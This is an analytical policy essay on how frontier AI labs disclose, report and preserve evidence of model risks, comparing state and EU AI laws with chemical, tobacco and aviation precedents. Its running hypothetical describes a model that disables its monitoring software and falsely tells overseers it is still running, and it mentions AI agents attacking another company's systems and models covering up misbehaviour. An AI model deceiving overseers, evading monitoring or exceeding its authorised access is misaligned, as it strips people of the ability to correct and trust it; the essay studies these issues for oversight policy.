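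The second change was EPA's amnesty for late substantial-risk notices, which began in 1991. Companies that searched their files and handed over studies they should have reported earlier paid the same fixed rates per study as 3M did later, up to $1 million per company. More than 120 companies took part and sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports.

This counts against the strongest form of the objection, because the duty to report hadn't stopped these companies from collecting evidence. They had collected it and not told EPA, which is what the example predicts when a rule exists but firms don't expect anyone to enforce it. However, we can't tell from the amnesty how many studies companies decided not to run, since those left nothing to hand over.

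The figure also overstates how much serious evidence the companies had held back, because a company reached the $1 million limit after 167 animal studies at $6,000 each and could submit any others at no extra charge. The amnesty also did not bring in DuPont's 1981 data on pregnant workers. Repeated amnesties would give companies less reason to report on time, because they would expect another one.

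The third case comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports and removed the names.

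If a pilot reports an incident to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the past five years can't use it. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year.

That number shows that many people will report their own mistakes if the report is confidential and has few consequences for them. It doesn't show how much safer flying became as a result, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were all improving too. It also doesn't show how often mistakes happen, since pilots choose what to report and have most reason to report mistakes they think somebody noticed. Pilots don't need to run a test to know that they flew at the wrong altitude, so the scheme tells us very little about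 people's willingness to look for problems they don't already know about.

### What carries over to AI labs

Frontier AI labs test their models partly to improve them, so the table row that includes a repair usually describes them best. They also need tests to know whether a fix worked, so they would want most of the results even if they had to publish all of them. The objection that disclosure rules discourage testing is therefore weaker for AI labs than for cigarette makers, which had no safe version to sell.

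The pressure not to look is stronger for tests that could only bring bad news. A study of whether a finished model can hide its abilities from evaluators might delay a launch without suggesting any remedy. A lab whose staff already suspect a problem is in the position of Bar-Gill and Porat's worried seller. But the pressure doesn't always come from a duty to disclose. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered a warning about poor monitoring by saying that testing had to move quickly, and a lab racing its competitors may avoid a test mainly because of the time it takes.

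Buyers seem especially unlikely to punish silence here. Few customers read a system card closely enough to notice a missing test, and fewer would conclude that the model had failed it. But customers aren't the only possible readers. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, separates rules that help people choose among existing products from rules that push sellers to make better ones. A system card that no customer reads could still lead to a better model if the lab fixes a fault rather than publish it. Researchers should therefore judge a disclosure rule by whether models become safer, as well as by what readers learn.

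Wagner's argument applies to some AI harms more than others. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim noticed and could say who had done it, so ignorance gave OpenAI little protection. If a chatbot slowly made some of its users more isolated or more credulous, those users would struggle to prove it without the lab's data. A lab that feared such claims would have a reason not to study whether its chatbot had these effects.

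The aviation scheme carries over better to a lab's staff than to the lab itself. An engineer who left a test environment badly secured is much like a pilot who misheard a clearance, and might report the mistake if doing so couldn't get them fired. A company deciding whether to reveal that its main product is dangerous has far more to lose than a pilot facing a suspension, and limited immunity from fines wouldn't protect its sales.

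Labs also choose which tests to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who can pick any test and reveal the result only if they like it. These sellers tend to choose simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass, and a regulator can make the results more informative by setting a minimum standard. Sellers who privately know that their product is good may choose a harder test to prove it, so a lab's choice of a demanding test is some evidence of confidence. But there is so little agreement on how to test for danger that a regulator that set a standard now could choose a bad one.

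## Disclosure rules for frontier AI labs

Legislators have so far avoided setting a minimum standard for safety tests. The laws on frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union mostly let each lab choose its own tests. They require the lab to publish how it manages risk, follow what it published and report certain incidents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first of the American laws, took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, finalized in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor has signed the final version, which is closer to California's law than the original was. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that Illinois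 modelled SB 315 substantially on the other two laws. In Europe the duties come from the EU AI Act, and labs can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
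| Which labs it covers | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Mainly large frontier developers | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", normally models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit | A summary of training data. Fuller safety reports go to the EU's AI Office |
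| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | A new office in the financial regulator, and attorney general | Independent auditors from 2028, emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
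| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California and New York, a lab can publish its risk assessments in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years. Labs must disclose redactions in the documents these laws require, whereas METR could tell readers about Anthropic's redactions only because the two had agreed on it.

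The state laws in California and New York also cover models that a lab uses only internally. A large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

### A model that deceives its overseers

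Suppose a lab tests an unreleased model on a task it could finish sooner by switching off the software that monitors it. In three runs out of ten, the model switches the software off and then reports to its overseers that the software is still running. The test takes place in a sealed environment, and nobody is harmed.

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with a model, death or injury caused by losing control of one, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A lab therefore doesn't have to report deception that it finds in such a test.

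New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline never starts. The same is probably true in Illinois, given where its law came from. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so the European deadlines wouldn't apply either.

Officials or the public may still hear about the deception later. If the lab already uses the model internally, the result may appear in its next confidential summary to the state, depending on whether the lab treats the test as part of a catastrophic risk assessment and how much it puts in the summary. If the lab releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results and, under the European code, send the AI Office a report on the model. If it never releases the model, it need not publish anything about the test.

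These routes can be slow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic made its Mythos Preview model available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. A lab could therefore test a model, use it internally and release it between two quarterly summaries.

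A publicly traded lab might have to tell its investors about a safety finding, but only if it matters to them. The SEC has declined to adopt specific disclosure rules for AI and relies on this general test, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings. The study points out that a risk to the people a company's AI affects may never cost the company anything.

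The exception for evaluations wouldn't apply if the model had switched off its monitoring while writing code for the lab's engineers. The lab would then have to report the deception, provided it accepted that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The same is probably true if the deception came as a surprise during a test of programming skill.

The exception has a sensible purpose. Labs run many tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as Anthropic's blackmail test. If labs had to report every such result within 72 hours, officials would receive many reports about invented situations, and labs would have a reason to run fewer tests. But a lab is most likely to find its first good evidence of deception in a test designed to provoke it. Legislators could have given these findings a longer reporting deadline instead of exempting them.

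Some real incidents fall outside the American definition too. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone or causing a catastrophe, the incident counts only if the agent also deceived its developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but warns against taking this as proof that the European system works. It argues that regulators will have to interpret the act in light of its purpose to keep similar incidents from going unreported.

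### Would these laws fail as the chemical duty did?

Section 8(e), the American duty to report chemical risks, applies even if nobody has been harmed, so it would have covered an equivalent finding about a chemical. The state AI laws are weaker on this point.

Like section 8(e), the AI laws leave the decision to report with the company that has the most to lose. A lab judges for itself whether a model's deception shows a materially higher risk, and outsiders lack the evidence to dispute its judgment.

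New York has at least made it harder for labs to delay reporting. Its 72-hour reporting deadline starts once a lab has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so putting off a formal conclusion doesn't give the lab more time. 3M put off its decision about sea mammals by waiting for a better measurement.

Like EPA, California's Office of Emergency Services has no reliable way to discover what a company has left out of its SB 53 reports, because the law gives it no power to inspect labs. Attorney General Rob Bonta can issue subpoenas, but OpenAI's response to his suggests that a lab may not give him everything he asks for.

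Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. According to an outline of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

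The auditor, however, checks whether the lab has followed its own framework. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes labs for writing the standards they are graded against. The group campaigns on this subject, but its point applies to the deception test. If a lab's framework doesn't require it to tell anyone about such a result, an auditor could find that the lab had fully complied. Still, an auditor who reads the lab's records would be in a much better position than EPA was with DuPont.

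The American fines are also small. A lab with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, earns $1 million in under 18 hours. Even DuPont's penalty, worth a few days of its PFOA revenue, was too little to matter much. The states set the main fine per violation, whereas section 8(e) allowed fines to be multiplied by the days of delay. The European maximum of 3% of turnover is about eleven days' revenue. Like DuPont, a lab probably has more to fear from lawsuits, and reporting early could bring them sooner.

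California and New York also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This rule may help. A lab that had seen its model deceive overseers would take a serious legal risk by assuring the public that the model never did so, though it could stay silent without breaking the rule.

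### What California took from tobacco and oil

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature praised the principles in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which came out three months before the governor signed the law. Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco industry in that report to argue for transparency. When the United States first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, tobacco companies lobbied for a one-line warning. They also fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules then overrode states' efforts to do more.

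Bommasani and colleagues think stronger warnings could have changed smoking behaviour more. They also argue that secrecy hurt the companies, since people injured by a product whose risks are hidden will predictably sue. They report that the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

Advocates of outside checks have cited the oil industry as an example. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and higher seas. An engineer from Stanford later warned the institute's climate task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that warning, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

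The oil industry's history is weaker evidence for disclosure rules than proponents who cite it suggest. They call the companies' internal evidence "conclusive", although Exxon's early papers often expressed doubt, and they treat the share of Exxon's forecasts that passed a statistical test as a measure of accuracy. Exxon also published much of its climate research, so a duty to disclose that research would have changed little. Its history better supports independent checks on what executives tell the public.

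Bommasani and colleagues added a caveat about AI companies' motives to both comparisons. They noted that many of these companies had called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but said it was too early to know whether real accountability would follow. That uncertainty is a good reason to "trust but verify", as they put it. If labs are candid, a duty to publish burdens them little, and if some are not, somebody has to check. SB 53 relies mostly on trust, because it requires a large lab to describe its approach to using outside evaluators but not to give any of them access.

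The report also gives examples of rules that worked without seriously harming an industry, including building codes, seat belt requirements and pesticide regulation. Pesticide regulation is the most useful example for AI because regulators judge a product from comprehensive toxicity studies.

### Seven policy options

Ezell and Bucknall propose seven kinds of policy to stop companies from hiding evidence of risk, including a duty to run particular tests. The second column gives examples.

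| Policy option | Example at an AI lab | State law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve scientific oversight | Independent scientists review the design of safety tests | Labs design their own |
| Alter liability and immunity rules | A lab that reports a danger promptly faces a smaller penalty | California and New York offer no such reduction |
| Externalise risk assessments | Outsiders run the tests or audit them | Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
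| Limit confidentiality protections | A lab can't use contracts to keep findings from regulators | California bans some contracts that silence safety staff |
| Protect people who report risks | A lab can't dismiss an engineer for warning the authorities | California protects some safety staff, and Illinois adds protections in 2027 |
| Expand legal privileges | Staff can review a failure without creating evidence for a lawsuit | California and New York create no such privilege |
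| Mandate experimentation | A lab must test every new model for deception | California and New York require no particular test |

Some of these options conflict. Limiting confidentiality lets outsiders see more of what a lab writes, while a wider privilege restricts that access in the hope that staff will write more. A legislature could combine the two by protecting candid discussion of a failure but not the test results.

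In the deception example, a duty to test would add nothing, because the lab has already run the test. A reduced penalty for prompt reporting wouldn't help much either while the lab has no duty to report. Letting someone outside the lab see the result in confidence would be more useful.

### Sending the details to fewer people

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that labs disclose different information to different groups. Only governments would learn how a lab builds its models and what training runs it plans. Governments, other labs and independent experts would all receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. These disclosures would include near misses and evidence that a model can deceive people. A lab would receive other labs' reports only if it contributed its own.

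The government bodies that receive this information would need secure systems, technical expertise, legal authority and independence. The recipients the states have chosen may not have the expertise. California and Illinois send reports to agencies that handle all kinds of emergencies. New York's new office may be better placed because large labs must pay its running costs. It can also consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for findings like the deception result without a new law.

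Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, apply a similar idea to models at work inside the labs. The public would get a general report, while regulators or evaluators such as METR would get the sensitive parts. A lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

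- What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training system does a human expert review, and how?

A lab that answered the first question honestly would have to say what it does when a model deceives its monitors, but it could still avoid disclosing that this had happened.

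*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a way to close that gap. At one of its four levels of disclosure, a researcher registers that a restriction exists, explains it, and releases the material once the risk has fallen. The paper compares this with drug companies, which keep manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and side-effect data. The lab with the deceptive model could announce the test and its result immediately and show the exact prompts only to vetted researchers. Outsiders would then know what to ask for, as Turner and colleagues did once they had the FDA's list of trials.

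### The case for narrow rules

The large labs accept that they should report some incidents, but want the law to define those incidents tightly. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out this position in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. It thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and early warning signs.

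The worry about trivial reports is reasonable, but there are only a few frontier labs, and NASA handles a very large number of aviation reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what happened. Laws in California and New York already address much of this concern. They ask for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and a lab can amend its report if it learns more later.

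A bigger problem with the voluntary channel is that companies can use it without informing governments. Under an agreement from March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum share some of their safety findings with each other. The Forum says this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", though it gives no examples, and that it is still exploring how to share with governments. The lab with the deceptive model could therefore warn its competitors without any official learning of it. The warning would be valuable, since the competitors' models may behave the same way, but the companies would still decide among themselves what the public needs to know.

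The forum also doesn't want sharing a finding to trigger a duty to report it, because it argues that companies would then share less. That is probably true, and it is another version of the worry that disclosure rules discourage testing. Lawmakers could address this concern by basing the duty on what a lab has found, whether or not it has told anyone, so that sharing creates no extra obligation.

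Labs may also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. A summary of IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggests limiting the liability that comes from reporting and having labs pay a deposit that they get back gradually as they report in good faith. The limit on liability would need to cover only the act of reporting, not the harm itself, or a lab could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it. The aviation scheme similarly excludes accidents from its protection.

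Security is the most serious objection to wider disclosure. A description of how a lab monitors its models could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade that monitoring. News that one lab has shifted much of its computing power to automated research could also push its competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues accept both points but reply that labs can share such details only with regulators or evaluators, through the secure channels that auditors already use. Methods for training a model to behave well are usually safer to publish than the design of a system for detecting misbehavior.

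Confidential reporting works only if the recipients can keep secrets and the labs trust them. California law limits reports on internal use to officials who need to see them, and exempts both these reports and incident reports from public records requests. Anthropic nevertheless refused to give a British parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report, so an offer of confidentiality may not be enough without a legal duty to disclose. Confidential reporting also gives the public very little information. From January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of incidents with the names removed.

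Charnock and colleagues expect the first report to take the most work and later ones to take fairly little, because labs already write system cards and risk assessments, but they give no figures. The states have reduced duplication by adopting similar rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a de facto national standard. There is also some evidence that disclosure is worth the effort. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Injuries are much easier to count than signs of deception, though, so a lab would have more room than a mine operator to present its record favourably.

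Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify what a lab reports about its internal models. They think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published framework creates a written record that regulators can use if a claim proves false. The history of older industries gives little support for this view. Tobacco and chemical companies also knew that their records might be used against them, and some responded by telling staff to write less down.

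## Record keeping and legal privilege at frontier AI labs

A regulator can check a lab's claims against its records only if the lab still has those records. Much of the evidence in the older cases survived by luck. Sumner Simpson's letters sat in a closet for years, and a few copies of Teague's cancer survey escaped collection. An AI lab keeps most of its evidence on servers, where an automatic setting can erase it every month without anyone deciding to hide anything.

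### What would survive at a lab

The lab's system card might mention in one sentence that the model switched off its monitoring software in three of ten test runs. To judge whether that sentence was fair, an outsider would need the transcripts, which record step by step what the model wrote and did. Drafts of the system card would show whether somebody had softened the wording, and staff messages might explain why.

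A checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, would be even more useful because an investigator could rerun the test on it. The older industries had no equivalent, so nobody could re-examine Gardner's mice once his slides were gone.

Text takes up little storage. A transcript of 100,000 words is about 600 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on one ordinary disk. Checkpoints are much larger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a copy from which engineers could resume training might take up 14. Saving one of those copies every hour for 90 days would require about 30 petabytes, but saving only the parameters once a week during the same run would require 26 terabytes. Storage costs can therefore justify keeping fewer checkpoints, but they hardly justify keeping none.

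Security is a better objection. Every stored checkpoint is another copy that somebody could steal, and early ones may lack the safety training that makes a released model refuse dangerous requests. Transcripts of biological weapons tests may contain instructions that nobody should have. Labs should therefore keep a few well-guarded copies. METR has warned that models are starting to cover up their misbehaviour, so a lab would need to store the logs of AI agents where the agents can't change them.

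### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Customers' conversations raise the hardest privacy questions. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI over the use of its articles, a federal court ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered even temporary chats and output that paying customers received through OpenAI's API, as Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Days later the court refused to narrow it, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

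In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI objected to a court order to keep deleted chats because it had promised to remove them within 30 days. The order did not cover enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose contracts say that OpenAI stores nothing. Everyone else could no longer permanently delete a conversation. That was a serious intrusion on people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but the newspaper also had a point, because it couldn't find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles in chats that no longer existed.

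The two sides eventually agreed to a narrower obligation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general preservation duty on 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving output for accounts linked to nearly ninety web domains listed by the news organisations. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the stored data.

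A lab can't make the same privacy argument about its own safety tests, because its testers wrote the prompts. The argument does apply to evidence of the slow harms that are hardest to prove, such as a chatbot making some users more isolated, because that evidence lies in months of private conversation. 30-day deletion removes the chats that users have discarded. Keeping a small random sample with the names removed would help, although people often reveal who they are in what they write.

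### When deletion becomes illegal

American companies can generally delete records until a dispute is in prospect, much as the Australian appeal court held in Rolah McCabe's case. After that, a legal hold applies, and the test is whether litigation was pending or reasonably foreseeable, according to *Rule 37(e)*, a law journal article on the federal rule about lost electronic records. The rule itself doesn't define when the hold begins.

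A lab's general warnings about catastrophe probably don't make any particular lawsuit foreseeable. But OpenAI must have expected legal trouble once it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so from then on it had to keep the relevant logs. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before. OpenAI may not have broken any rule if routine deletion had already erased the logs from those weeks.

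The penalties for losing records depend mostly on intent. *Amended Rule 37(e)* lets a court act if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve records and the lost ones can't be replaced. The court can then repair the damage to the other side's case, but it can tell jurors to assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent.

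Google, which owns the lab Google DeepMind, met that standard in a case brought by the games company Epic. Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, and the company left this choice to staff who were under a legal hold. In 2023 the judge found that Google had intended to deprive Epic of evidence. He let the jury draw its own conclusions about the lost chats, and Google lost the case.

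Destroying records can also be a crime. Under Section 1519 of the U.S. Code's Title 18 (*Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*), anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The investigation need not have started, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one.

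Congress passed section 1519 in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. According to the law firm Proskauer, prosecutors in that case had to use a witness tampering law to charge people with telling others to shred. Under section 1519, an executive who erased test transcripts to keep them from a federal inquiry could go to prison, but it would be very hard to convict an executive who had approved 30-day deletion years earlier to save money.

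### What the AI laws require labs to keep

California's SB 53 requires a lab to keep material it redacts from its published documents for five years, and sets no other retention period (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule. Neither law lists failure to keep this material as a violation that carries a fine. A lab that destroyed it early might therefore avoid a fine, unless it had promised in its safety framework to keep it, because breaking the framework does carry one.

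According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of the New York law would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward, and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 removed both duties. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* contained a similar duty to keep the protocol.

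Illinois protects the audit report better than the evidence behind it. A lab must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. But the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, lets the lab restrict auditors from taking notes or keeping copies. If the final law does the same and the lab later deletes what its auditor read, there may be no other copy.

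The European code comes closest to preserving test results. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a lab keeps a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. This period never starts for a model that is never put on the market. The lab keeps the information it gathers about serious incidents for at least five years. It must also keep track of its key decisions about risk, but the code doesn't say how long it must keep those records.

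| Record | What it could show later | Required period, if no legal hold applies |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted passages of published documents | What the public didn't see | Five years in the three states |
| Descriptions and results of safety tests | What the lab says it found | Ten years after release under the EU code |
| Transcripts of those tests | Whether the description was fair | None |
| Logs of AI agents | When staff could have noticed a problem | None, except for information gathered on a serious incident under the EU code |
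| Staff messages | What managers knew | None |
| Checkpoints | Whether a result holds up when someone repeats the test | None |
| Drafts of system cards | Whether someone removed a finding | None |

Five years is also short by the standards of the older cases. The EPA received DuPont's 1981 data on pregnant workers in 2001. American chemical companies have to keep records of alleged harm to their employees' health for 30 years. AI models go out of date much faster than chemicals do, but a lawsuit over a disaster could still depend on what a lab saw in an earlier model.

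### Sending safety work through lawyers

Legal privilege can keep a record hidden even when the lab has preserved it. Suppose the lab's legal department commissions the deception test, and the researchers address their report to a lawyer. If someone sues, the lab claims privilege and the opponent sees only a short description of the report, which is all Minnesota's lawyers saw of Rodgman's 1955 report.

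The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the facts underlying a communication with a lawyer. A plaintiff could still ask a researcher under oath whether a model had switched off its monitor. But the plaintiff would have to suspect it first, and the researcher would have to remember the details.

Courts disagree about when privilege protects documents that serve both legal and non-legal purposes. The federal appeals court that covers California asks whether the primary purpose was legal. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has protected an internal investigation because legal advice was one of its significant purposes. The Supreme Court agreed to consider the question, then dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding it.

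The closest precedent for an AI incident may be the theft of customer data from Capital One, an American bank, in 2019. The bank already had a contract with a security firm, Mandiant. After the theft, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work under their direction, and the bank claimed that the resulting report was protected as preparation for litigation. A federal judge ordered the bank to hand it over because Mandiant would have written a similar report anyway. On that reasoning, a lab would struggle to protect its report on a test it runs before every release, but would have a better chance with a report on an unusual investigation that its lawyers designed from the start.

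Labs must send California summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, with no stated exception for assessments that lawyers commission. A lab might still argue that a particular memo was legal advice and not an assessment. How courts would apply the crime-fraud exception is also uncertain, since they treated the same Meta documents very differently.

### A privilege for candid reviews

Some lawyers want more secrecy, arguing that people won't examine their own failures honestly if a jury may read the result. They want courts to recognise a self-critical analysis privilege, which would protect a company's critical review of itself if the company expected the review to stay confidential and kept it so. The privilege would also require that such reviews strongly serve the public interest and that companies would probably stop doing them if opponents in court could obtain them.

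The legal privilege for self-critical analysis began in hospitals. In 1970 a federal judge in Washington refused to give a dead patient's estate the minutes of meetings where staff had reviewed his care, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other openly without confidentiality. Most courts have since been much less receptive. In 1992 the appeals court that covers California refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. It reasoned that companies would continue such reviews anyway because they had many reasons to prevent accidents, including avoiding lawsuits.

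Courts have disagreed about whether airlines must disclose voluntary safety reports in litigation. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge protected reports that pilots had filed under the airline's voluntary safety programme. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, another judge ordered the airline to hand over reports of the same kind. An engineer at an AI lab could not rely on such uncertain protection when deciding how frankly to write.

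Legislation has worked better. Nearly every state protects hospital peer reviews, and since 2005 a federal law has shielded safety reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations. The federal privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record. Similarly, people suing over a plane crash can use the factual findings of National Transportation Safety Board investigators, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause.

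A similar law for AI labs would have to let courts obtain the logs of an agent's escape. Otherwise, labs could use the privilege to do lawfully what the tobacco companies tried to do with their special projects. The law would also have to require labs to keep the logs, because without them plaintiffs would get neither the privileged discussion nor the facts.

### Whether it pays to write things down

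Company lawyers have long advised employees to be careful about what they write, but Google went well beyond warning engineers to avoid words like "negligence". In the US government's case over its search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that the company had succeeded in training its staff not to create bad evidence. Employees had also copied lawyers into messages that didn't need legal advice. Mehta did not penalize Google for the chats it had not kept, but he ruled against the company on the main question using the evidence that remained.

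*Catastrophic Liability* argues the opposite, that thorough safety records lower both the risk of harm and the cost of being sued. Its legal argument begins with a 1932 case in which a court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because they had not fitted a working radio receiver. Few other owners had fitted one either, but a receiver was cheap compared with what it could save. On the same principle, an AI lab can't defend itself merely by showing that its rivals were equally careless. It needs evidence that its own precautions were reasonable, and records made at the time are the best evidence.

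The paper also draws on nuclear power research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. This is useful evidence of what these professionals believe, but it doesn't compare how companies with good and poor records fared in court. US law also caps nuclear operators' liability for an accident, and AI labs have no such cap.

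Which of the two kinds of advice suits a lab depends on how it responds to what it finds. If a lab finds that its model deceives its monitors, then fixes the problem and retests the model, the file will help it in court, but the same test result becomes strong evidence for the plaintiff if the lab releases the model unchanged. Lawyers who don't know how their client will respond have some reason to recommend writing less.

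If a lab follows its lawyers' advice to avoid writing frank memos about risk, executives lose information they need to decide whether to release a model. Instagram's chief executive learned in court that lawyers had taken data out of his presentation. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the system in Japan's nuclear industry encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures continued.
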